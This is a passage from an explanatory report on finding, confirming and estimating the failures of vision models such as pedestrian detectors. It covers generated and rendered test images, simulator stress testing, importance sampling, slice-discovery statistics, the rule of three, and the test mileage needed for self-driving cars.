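Results on harder images are more mixed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) used nearly 3,000 photographs on which GPT-4o mostly disagreed with corrected human labels. Annotators relabeled them, choosing among several labels without knowing where each came from. They accepted GPT-4o's label, alone or alongside the human one, for about half the images. Scoring the same answers against the new labels raised GPT-4o's measured accuracy from 34% to 55%. Newer models would presumably do better, but the human labels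 were clearly unreliable too.

People who work with a model's suggestions can adopt its mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for faults in video games were more accurate with a model's help, but the model's errors misled them. Also giving them background knowledge about the game reduced the harm from these errors.

One way to save effort is to use the strongest judge only on suspicious cases. *AutoVDC* (2025), a method for finding wrong labels in driving images, first runs an ordinary detector and picks out the places where its output differs most from the existing labels. A multimodal model then examines only those places. A team testing a detector could adapt this by having a multimodal model label the new images and sending a person the ones on which the model and the detector disagree. The person should also check a random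 sample of the images on which the two agree, because otherwise nobody would see the mistakes they share.

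## Testing with generated images and simulated scenes

Even a large collection of images can lack a condition because it is rare, such as a horse on a motorway, or dangerous to stage, such as a child running out in front of a lorry. Conditions can also occur together. On a wet night, headlights reflect off the road, people carry umbrellas and drops collect on the lens. If a pedestrian detector fails on wet nights, its engineers can't easily tell from ordinary photographs which of these caused the failures.

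Software can produce images of such conditions and change one thing while keeping the rest the same. But generated images can be wrong in ways that photographs can't, so a failure on a generated image still needs checking on real ones.

### Generating images and describing the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used an image generator to look for mistakes in ResNet-50. For photographs of flies, the search went like this:

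1. Google's image generator Imagen makes many images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. ResNet-50 classifies them, and the program keeps the serious mistakes, ignoring confusions between closely related categories.
3. A captioning model describes the images that ResNet-50 got wrong. One description mentioned a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a green background.
4. Imagen makes new images from the description, and the program compares the error rate on these with the original rate.
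5. The program tries each part of the description separately and drops adjectives, looking for a shorter version that still causes errors.

For flies, the short version was "it is on a flower". The researchers chose three objects at random and picked one wrong answer to look for with each:

| Object | Added to the prompt | Wrong answer | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | On a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
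| Crayfish | In a net | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | Green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Putting the fly on a flower made the "bee" mistake about 500 times as common, mostly because the mistake was so rare without the flower. Errors of all kinds on flies rose about ninefold, from 0.48% to 4.11%. Measuring such low rates takes many images, and the plain Persian cat prompt alone needed 9.1 million.

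Imagen itself might have caused these failures, so the researchers repeated the fly and crayfish tests with other generators. In DALL·E 2 images, ResNet-50 labeled 9 of 30 flies on flowers as bees, but none of 30 plain flies. The researchers then collected real photographs from Google Image Search, 30 for each query. "Bee" errors rose from zero to two when the fly was on a flower, and "chain-link fence" errors rose from zero to four when the crayfish was in a net.

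The results on real photographs are weak evidence. If flowers made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance that both "bee" errors fell among the flower photographs, and the equivalent chance for the nets is about one in 18. The errors increased in every test, so the failures are probably real, but 30 photographs are too few to measure how common they are.

The generated images were also much easier to classify than real ones. ResNet-50 misclassified 8% of real test photographs of flies, compared with 0.48% of generated images, and 16% of real test photographs of Persian cats, compared with 0.11% of generated images. A team can use generated images to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often its system will fail in use.

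### Changing one thing in a photograph

Editing a real photograph gives a cleaner comparison because most of the picture stays the same. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background, an adjective or the main subject. An image generator then edits the photograph to match. Filters reject any caption that changes the labelled object and reject any image that doesn't fit its new caption.

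ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled", but mislabelled the image after LANCE replaced the huskies with schnauzers. The model was also sensitive to the background colour behind howler monkeys and to the type of vehicle around a seat belt.

The researchers tested four models on about 780 edited images from 15 categories in which models tend to rely on the surroundings. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. To check that the generator's style had not caused the drop, they used it to reproduce the original photographs without edits. Accuracy on these copies was within 0.4 points of accuracy on the originals.

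That check can't detect mistakes in the edits, such as one that replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Fifteen people reviewed a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label still fitted 95% of the time. If the other 5% no longer showed the labelled object, even a perfect model would appear to lose 5 points, about as much as some real models lost.

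The specific patterns are therefore more useful than the average drop. For example, anyone can look for real photographs of other breeds pulling sleds and test the model on them, although Prabhu and colleagues did not report doing so.

An edit can also change more than its caption specifies. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. The X-ray editor RoentMod had the same problem with enlarged hearts.

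### Rendering scenes from 3D models

A renderer, the kind of software used to make video games and animated films, draws only what someone specifies, which makes it easier to isolate the cause of a failure. If a model recognises a rendered elephant on a road but not the identical elephant in a museum, the background must have caused the failure.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for such tests. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings, then chooses what to vary, such as pose, zoom, background or time of day. These factors could come from a list of conditions of use. The tool renders combinations of these factors, runs the vision model on each image, and shows which combinations caused errors.

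In a test on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the model usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not against one sunlit mountain landscape. Varying zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

ResNet-18 also did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, and wondered whether the model relied on the coffee. So they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The model's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures in only 21% of camera positions. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The whole test took one researcher less than a day.

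This mug may not have been typical, though. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the model recognised it only 13% of the time, compared with 42% for real photographs of mugs.

*3DB* includes one of the better tests of whether results on rendered scenes hold in real ones. The researchers made a 3D model of a real room and, for each of several objects, selected five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes in the room with the real objects and photographed them. The model was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

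Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, possibly because their surfaces are hard to render accurately. A team testing a pedestrian detector should therefore be careful with rendered images of reflective clothing and wet roads, which also require accurate reflections.

*PUG* (2023) uses a video game engine to make more realistic scenes. One of its test sets has 88,328 images of objects from 151 categories and varies one factor at a time. These are some of the accuracies it reports, in per cent:

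| Model | Ordinary photographs | Varied background | Varied size | Varied light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 34.6 | 46.4 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 19.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 72.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 4.3 |

ViT-Large beat Swin on ordinary photographs but did worse in all three rendered tests, so the renderings could help a team choose between them. The low scores are harder to interpret because, without matching real photographs, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the change in light and how much from the images looking like a video game.

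### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Some failures develop over several seconds, as in the Uber crash, where the software kept changing its label for the woman. A driving simulator can show these failures, unlike a still image, and an algorithm can control what happens in the simulation at each moment.

Adaptive stress testing, a method for finding failures in simulation, began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the method found several kinds of near-collision in tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The results contributed to the system's certification.

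It is easy to make a simulated car hit someone by having a pedestrian sprint at it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the goal as

maximise p(x), subject to the run with disturbances x ending in failure

Here x is a sequence of disturbances, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading, and p(x) is its probability under a model of the real world.

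Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the algorithm chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how far off the car's sensor readings are. It learns by trial and error from these scores:

- Each choice costs a penalty, which is larger for more unusual choices.
- If the run ends in a collision, there is no further penalty.
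- If the run ends without one, the penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The distance term ranks a near miss above a wide one, so the algorithm can improve before it causes a collision. In some versions, the score for each choice is the logarithm of its probability. If the choices are independent, these scores add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. For example, log 0.1 + log 0.01 = log 0.001.

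The algorithm found collisions in all three set-ups that Koren's team tried. In one, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In the other two, the pedestrian was at fault, so the engineers had nothing to fix. The team suggests counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, though this requires a formal definition of blame.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, still counts many failures that aren't the tested car's fault. It also describes a set of 52 test scenarios, only 4 of which were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

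In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in perception rather than in driving decisions. They added simulated rain to 123 real lidar scenes recorded in clear weather. The search algorithm chose the rain at each step. They counted a failure when the system lost track of another vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres or badly mispredicted its path.

In heavy rain, the search found failures in 51% of the scenes, while the same number of random tries found them in 25%. In one scene, the rain made a car driving straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's lane, which could have caused needless hard braking. The study did not include recordings made in real rain, so it's unclear how many of these failures would happen on the road.

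Until recently, researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the software that plans the movements of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. A simple driving model crashed in 40% of random runs, but the commercial software didn't crash in any of 2,000.

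Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but this is not the truck's crash rate, because the algorithm chose the errors. The algorithm also kept repeating a single pattern of errors.

The researchers compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which starts with random runs, keeps the 30% in which the vehicles came closest, trains a generator on the errors in those runs, and repeats the process with errors from the generator. Diffusion-based sampling caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time. Better planning might have avoided the other five.

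Warner and colleagues based the size of the errors on a safety requirement, not on measurements of a real sensor, and they have not yet tested whether the failures occur outside the simulator. A search like this may also miss many failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods that hunt for individual failures usually cover only some of the ways a system can fail.

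### Importance sampling

Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often it happens. Estimating the rate by counting failures in random simulations can take a very long time. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), one simulated lander failed about once in 1.8 million runs. That estimate took 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing.

Importance sampling makes rare conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards:

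estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), adding up only the runs that fail

N is the number of runs, p(xᵢ) is the real probability of the conditions in run i, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulator.

Suppose low sun shines into the pedestrian detector's camera at 1 in 1,000 crossings, and the detector misses the pedestrian at 20% of those crossings and at no others. Its true failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If the team simulates 1,000 crossings at random, it has an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

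Now suppose the team puts low sun in half of the 1,000 runs. It will see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. The typical error is about 10%. By the formula in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025), random sampling would need about 500,000 runs to reach the same precision.

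The method can also give a precise estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose the detector also fails at 1 in 2,000 of the crossings without low sun, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then about 0.0007. But the 500 runs without low sun have a 78% chance of showing no failure, which would leave the estimate around 0.0002. If one failure occurs, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.0022.

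*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns in general terms that importance sampling can fail when the simulated conditions don't cover the ones that matter. The method is a good way to measure a failure that a team has already found, but its results are poor evidence that there are no others.

Software can also choose which conditions to make more common. In the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe, the program keeps the runs that came closest to failure, makes similar conditions more common, and repeats. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that professional testers of self-driving cars already use related methods but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

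### Inputs that a model can't tell apart

Many multimodal models first convert a picture or phrase into an embedding. If two clearly different inputs have almost the same embedding, any system that relies on these embeddings will struggle to distinguish them. Developers can use software to search for such pairs without knowing what kind of failure to expect.

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, a program that finds failures using text. It collects pairs of phrases that CLIP wrongly treats as equivalent, then uses a language model to describe the patterns among them. It found 14 patterns, including that CLIP tends to ignore words for quantity, as in "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". The same phrases caused mistakes in image generators such as Midjourney 5.1 and DALL-E. MultiMon can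 also search for failures relevant to one use, such as self-driving cars.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looks for pairs of images with similar embeddings in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2, a model that learned from images without text. People then examine each pair and write questions about the visible difference. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options would score 25%. All the models tested, including GPT-4V, had trouble with simple visual details.

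GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because a team can build a new test from the embedding its own system uses. The test uses existing images, so an image generator can't have caused the failures.

Rendered images can help locate this kind of failure. *PUG* asked CLIP and similar models to choose between captions such as "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right" and the reverse. The models chose correctly 53–56% of the time, barely better than guessing. *PUG* also tests whether a model can recognise the animals, so an engineer can distinguish a failure to recognise them from confusion about left and right.

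### When the generator is at fault

The main objection to generated tests is that an apparent failure of the vision model may be the generator's mistake. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even when the prompt was clear. That is higher than ResNet-50's error rate on any of their three plain prompts. When they asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon, one image had the lemon but no visible saltshaker. A model that answered "lemon" would have been right, but the program would have recorded an error.

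Someone has to look at a sample of the generated images, because testing more models and filtering automatically can both miss faulty ones. In a larger set of generated failures, a second, separately trained ResNet-50 also misclassified 78% of the images that the first got wrong. This suggests that the failures aren't specific to one trained copy, but every model would also fail on an image labelled "saltshaker" that contains no saltshaker. LANCE's automatic filter uses CLIP, which is poor at counting, so it might well accept an image with the wrong number of pedestrians.

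The generator may also be unable to produce unexpected images. Wiles's search found that ResNet-50 sometimes misclassified Persian cats on green backgrounds as snow leopards. When the researchers prompted for a cat walking in snow, the mistake was five times as common as on green backgrounds. The search had missed this, probably because Imagen seldom produced snow unless the prompt mentioned it. Imagen produced other rare things too often. About 1 in 10,000 real crayfish is blue, but 9% of the generated images contained a blue one.

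A team can partly get around this by writing prompts from a hazard checklist, so that the generator includes conditions it would otherwise leave out. This works only for conditions that someone can name and the generator can draw accurately. A generator trained on web photographs may be unable to reproduce how headlights smear across a wet lens on one particular camera.

Real photographs are the best check, and they become much cheaper once the team knows what to photograph. If the invented company had found its night-rain failure in generated images, it could have sent a car out on a few wet nights instead of filming every combination on its list. (The number of photographs it would need is a question for the next section.)

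Software agents, such as the one that reported YOLOv8's reliance on crosswalks, can now do much of this work. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which was built to test AI agents rather than vision models, writes its own tests and tries to find as many distinct failure modes as it can on a fixed budget. It validates each new test before using it to see whether an error recurs. An agent that tests vision models could take the same precaution by confirming that each picture matches its label before counting an error.

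## Checking that a failure is real and estimating how many remain

The hypothetical pedestrian-detection company could now have a long list of suspected failures from slice discovery software, people's searches and generated images. Some will be errors that clustered by chance, and others will be real failures that are described wrongly. Fixing a failure that doesn't exist wastes money and can make the detector worse on other images. The list also leaves out failures nobody has found, so the company needs a rough estimate of how many there are.

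### Chance failures among many slices

Suppose the company's software divides 10,000 test images into 200 slices of 50, and the detector's true error rate is 10% in every slice. A slice will contain five errors on average, but it has a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more. About five of the 200 slices will therefore show an error rate of 20% or higher by chance and look like failure modes.

Real software is likely to produce more false discoveries than this, because Domino and PlaneSpot use the model's errors to form their slices. The errors used to find a slice can't also count as evidence that the slice is bad.

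One remedy is to require stronger evidence when making many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of slices. With 200 slices, the cut-off becomes 0.025%, and a slice of 50 images needs at least 15 errors to meet it. The other remedy is to describe what the images in a suspicious slice have in common, collect new images that fit the description, and count errors only on those.

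To compare them, suppose that 10 of the 200 slices really have an error rate of 25% and the other 190 have the ordinary 10%. These are the average results:

| Rule for keeping a slice | Real failures kept, out of 10 | False ones kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 errors | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| At least 15 errors (Bonferroni) | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| At least 10 errors, then at least 10 more in 50 fresh images | 7.0 | 0.1 |

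Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false discoveries but also three-quarters of the real ones. Testing on fresh images works much better, but it requires about 650 new labels for the roughly 13 slices that pass the first step.

If the team can't get fresh images, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction as a compromise. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the slices kept, rather than the chance of keeping any. To hold that share to 10%, the team ranks the 200 slices by the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many errors, lowest first. It then finds the largest k for which the kth slice's probability is at most k × 10% / 200, and keeps the top k. If it keeps ten slices, it should expect no more than about one to be false.

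Even a real failure will usually have a lower error rate on fresh images, because the software selected it partly for errors that occurred by chance in the original images. The error rate on the fresh images is the one to report.

The number of fresh images needed to confirm a failure depends on how much the condition raises the error rate. For the detector's suspected 40% error rate at night in the rain, against 3% elsewhere, 20 images are enough. With a 40% error rate, the detector would make four or more errors on those images 98% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time at a 3% error rate. Measuring the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 images. If the condition only doubled the error rate, from 3% to 6%, the company would need about 300 images for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

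All these figures assume independent images, so the company should send its car out on several nights and to several places.

### Testing the suspected cause

New images can confirm that the detector fails on wet nights, but they may not show why. To test a suspected cause, the team has to change it and keep everything else the same.

For example, a team could photograph 50 street scenes twice, once with a clean lens and once with a wet one. Suppose the detector does equally well on both versions of 36 scenes, fails only with the wet lens in 12, and fails only with the clean lens in 2. The 36 scenes with equal results don't show which condition is worse. If wetting the lens made no difference, each of the other 14 failures would be equally likely to occur with the lens wet or clean, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

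If the team edits images instead of taking new ones, it also needs a control for the editing, such as the random patches that DeGrave's team swapped in the COVID-19 study.

In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues use a weaker kind of evidence, which is a steady rise in errors as objects fit a description more closely. This needs no new images and is more convincing than a single difference in error rates between two groups. However, it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, wetter scenes in existing photographs may also be darker, so the darkness could be causing the errors.

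### Whether people describe the failure correctly

A person has to look at a slice and describe the problem before anyone can collect fresh images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people describe the problem correctly.

They trained ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and planted no failures in it. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that drew misclassified images at random, making 60 slices in total.

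Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had made them. For each slice, they saw 20 images, described a group of images they thought the model did badly on, and marked the images that matched their description. Three students saw each slice, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs of the same object by how well they matched the text. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the object. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44 descriptions.

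| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a company that acted on those would have sent its cars to photograph the wrong things.

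The students found the software's slices easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted more of the images were not noticeably more likely to be correct. Among slices from the two programs, the correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was only 0.06. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all of these slices.

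A slice can consist entirely of errors even when the model does no worse on the kind of image it describes than on others. Suppose a model misses 10% of all giraffes, including 40 of 400 giraffes standing behind trees. A program that looks for errors could put 20 of those 40 misses into one slice, and every image in it would fit the description "giraffes behind trees". The model would be wrong on the whole slice only because the slice leaves out the 360 giraffes behind trees that the model got right.

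The three students also disagreed about what the slices showed. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the programs' slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of slices, they gave three different descriptions.

The sample was small, and doctors or driving engineers might do better on images they know well. The checks were also approximate. The model found 58% of all the broccoli but 88% of the broccoli in the photographs CLIP ranked as most typical, probably because CLIP ranks clear views higher. In a trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching images was 47% with one search method and 30% with another. Some individual verdicts could therefore be wrong, although the main findings held under every method the researchers tried. The 44 descriptions they couldn't check are a bigger limitation for finding unknown failures, since a description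 with few matching images may well refer to a rare condition.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) accepts the criticism that discovered slices can mislead. It presents SemSlicer, which works on text rather than images and tries to find every example that fits a description, including those the model got right. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that there is still no standard way to evaluate slice discovery, partly because people label the same images differently. In 2026 Konforti and colleagues scored their slices by how purely each one matched a known failing group. They acknowledge that this measure may favour many small slices over a few large ones. It also can't show whether a person would draw the right conclusion from the slices.

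A sensible precaution is to have two or three people describe each slice separately and to test every distinct description on fresh images. Several of the students asked to see more photographs while writing their descriptions. Johnson's team suggests showing people counterexamples, meaning images that fit their description but the model got right.

### What a test with no failures shows

Confirming the failures on a list leaves open how many others remain undiscovered. The simplest evidence about those is a test in which the system doesn't fail.

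Suppose the detector's true error rate is p and it processes n independent images. The chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector makes no errors on n fresh images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 300 images the bound is about 1%, so if the true rate were higher than 1%, a test with no errors would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

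The bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the test and can be much looser for any one of them. A test on 10,000 images with no errors would put the overall error rate below 0.03%. If only 200 of them showed night rain, the bound for night rain would be 1.5%. For a condition with 20 images it would be about 14%, and for a condition with none there would be no bound.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

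The rule of three requires a great deal of testing when failures must be very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to travel 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

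That is the most favourable case. If the cars do kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such billion-mile estimates for relying on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the approximation works reasonably well for RAND's 8.8 billion and 5 billion figures, which involve about 96 and 43 expected deaths, and the 275 million figure doesn't use it.

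Less severe outcomes are much easier to test. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a system would need to drive only about 4 million miles without a reported injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

Waymo has now driven roughly the distance that RAND considered impractical, though it did so while carrying passengers, not while testing before release. Its taxis, which operate in five US urban areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) gave in March, they would have passed 275 million in early July.

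That doesn't meet the RAND standard. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The total therefore can't be taken as miles without a death. It also pools many versions of the software. The cities get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

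The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is good evidence that the whole system, of which vision is one part, is safer than human drivers on those roads. But the figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out a failure in some rare condition.

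### How many failures will be of a new kind

Testers can use the failures they have already found to estimate how likely the next one is to be a new kind. Suppose the company has logged 120 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next failure has a 12/120 = 10% chance of being a kind that isn't yet in the log.

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 120 failures at random and look for its kind among the other 119. There is a 10% chance that we won't find it, because only 12 of the 120 are the sole example of their kind. The next failure we find relates to the existing 120 in nearly the same way, so the chance that it is a new kind is also about 10%.

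In symbols, the same reasoning starts with pₖ, the probability that the next failure is of kind k. After N failures, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of N × pₖ × (1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by N gives the sum of pₖ × (1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is the sum of pₖ × (1 − pₖ)ᴺ, which is almost identical when N is large.

If the 120 failures came from 40,000 images, the detector fails on 0.3% of images. About a tenth of those failures will be of a new kind, or 0.03% of all images. This estimate doesn't measure how many new kinds there are or how dangerous they might be. It is also rough, because if another eight kinds appeared twice each, a standard approximate 95% range for the share of failures that are of a new kind runs from about 2% to 18%.

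Good–Turing depends on several assumptions that a team can easily violate:

- People have to sort failures into kinds consistently. If they file everything under "missed pedestrian", no kind appears only once and the estimate drops to zero. If they treat every umbrella as a separate kind, it rises towards 100%. The disagreements among Johnson's students suggest that this is a real problem.
- The log has to include the failures that matter. A confident miss that nobody notices never enters it, so the estimate covers only the sort of failure that people detect.
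- The failures have to come from ordinary use or a random sample of it. A log from a guided search or a stress test mostly reflects where the search went.
- The system has to stay the same. Fixing failures along the way changes what will fail next.

Distribution shift makes the estimate wrong even if the team does everything else right. Suppose all 120 failures came from cities without snow, and the company then expands so that 20% of its driving is in snow, where failures are three times as common and all of new kinds. Driving in snow will then account for 0.2 × 3 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) = 43% of failures. If a tenth of the other failures are also new, about 49% of all failures will be of new kinds, rather than the estimated 10%.

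The rule of three has the same weakness. If a test set contains no snow, finding no failures in it gives no bound on the failure rate when driving in snow, however many images the set includes.

### Combining a test with earlier evidence

Neither estimate uses anything the team knew before the test, such as simulation results or the presence of a simple backup brake. Bayesian methods use this knowledge to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update the prior with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior's details.

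*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires much less from the assessor, who states only the lowest failure rate that is physically possible and how confident they are that the system has met its engineering goal. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever one makes the system look worst.

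In their example, the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, and the claim to be proved is only that the cars are no worse than people. The worst prior puts all the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the human rate. If θ is the confidence, ε the goal and p the human rate, then after n miles without a death

odds that the claim is true = θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ

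An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. The odds must roughly double, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, which must grow 171-fold to reach 19 to 1. That takes 476 million miles.

A confident assessor loses the advantage once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, this method would require 79 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, even if the assessor started with 90% confidence. RAND's figure is 5 billion.

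Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe, and their example relies partly on simple backup systems that don't use machine learning. The 90% is much harder to justify for a learned vision system with no such backup, and its unknown failure modes are a further reason for doubt.

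The method is more practical for modest targets. To show that a farm vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 miles, a confident assessor would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, while the classical method would require two to three times as many.

### Deciding whether to release

Deciding whether to release a system requires judgement as well as calculation. The team has to weigh how often each confirmed failure will arise, how much harm it does, and how loose the bounds are for conditions the team has barely tested. Before running the final test, the team should write down which results would stop the release, because afterwards it will be tempted to find reasons to discount a bad result. Waymo says it judges each release candidate against acceptance criteria and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and later checks those judgements against crash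 statistics.

If a failure is too serious to accept, the team can fix it and test again. Fixing one failure sometimes reduces others. *HiBug2* describes a model that did badly on images of white, sitting teddy bears. Further training on such images improved its accuracy on them and on overlapping slices.

But a retrained model may have new weaknesses, as the near-identical copies in D'Amour's experiments did, so the team has to repeat all the tests, not only the one that failed. The team also needs to test on images it didn't use for the repair. If the fixed detector makes 6 errors on 200 new images of wet nights, the measured error rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the error rate on wet nights could still be twice that in other conditions.

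Zhao and colleagues calculate how much road testing a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal and has only a weaker belief that it is at least as safe as its predecessor. A downward trend in failures can't replace this testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every version needs some road testing because reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next.

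Narrowing the conditions of use is faster. The company could release the detector for dry weather only, which would also make its test images a better match for actual use. This protects people only from failures that someone has identified, and the car has to recognise when it has left the permitted conditions. Drizzle at dusk is hard to classify, and rain can start halfway through a journey. (The section on trial running and monitoring after release covers how to detect such changes.)

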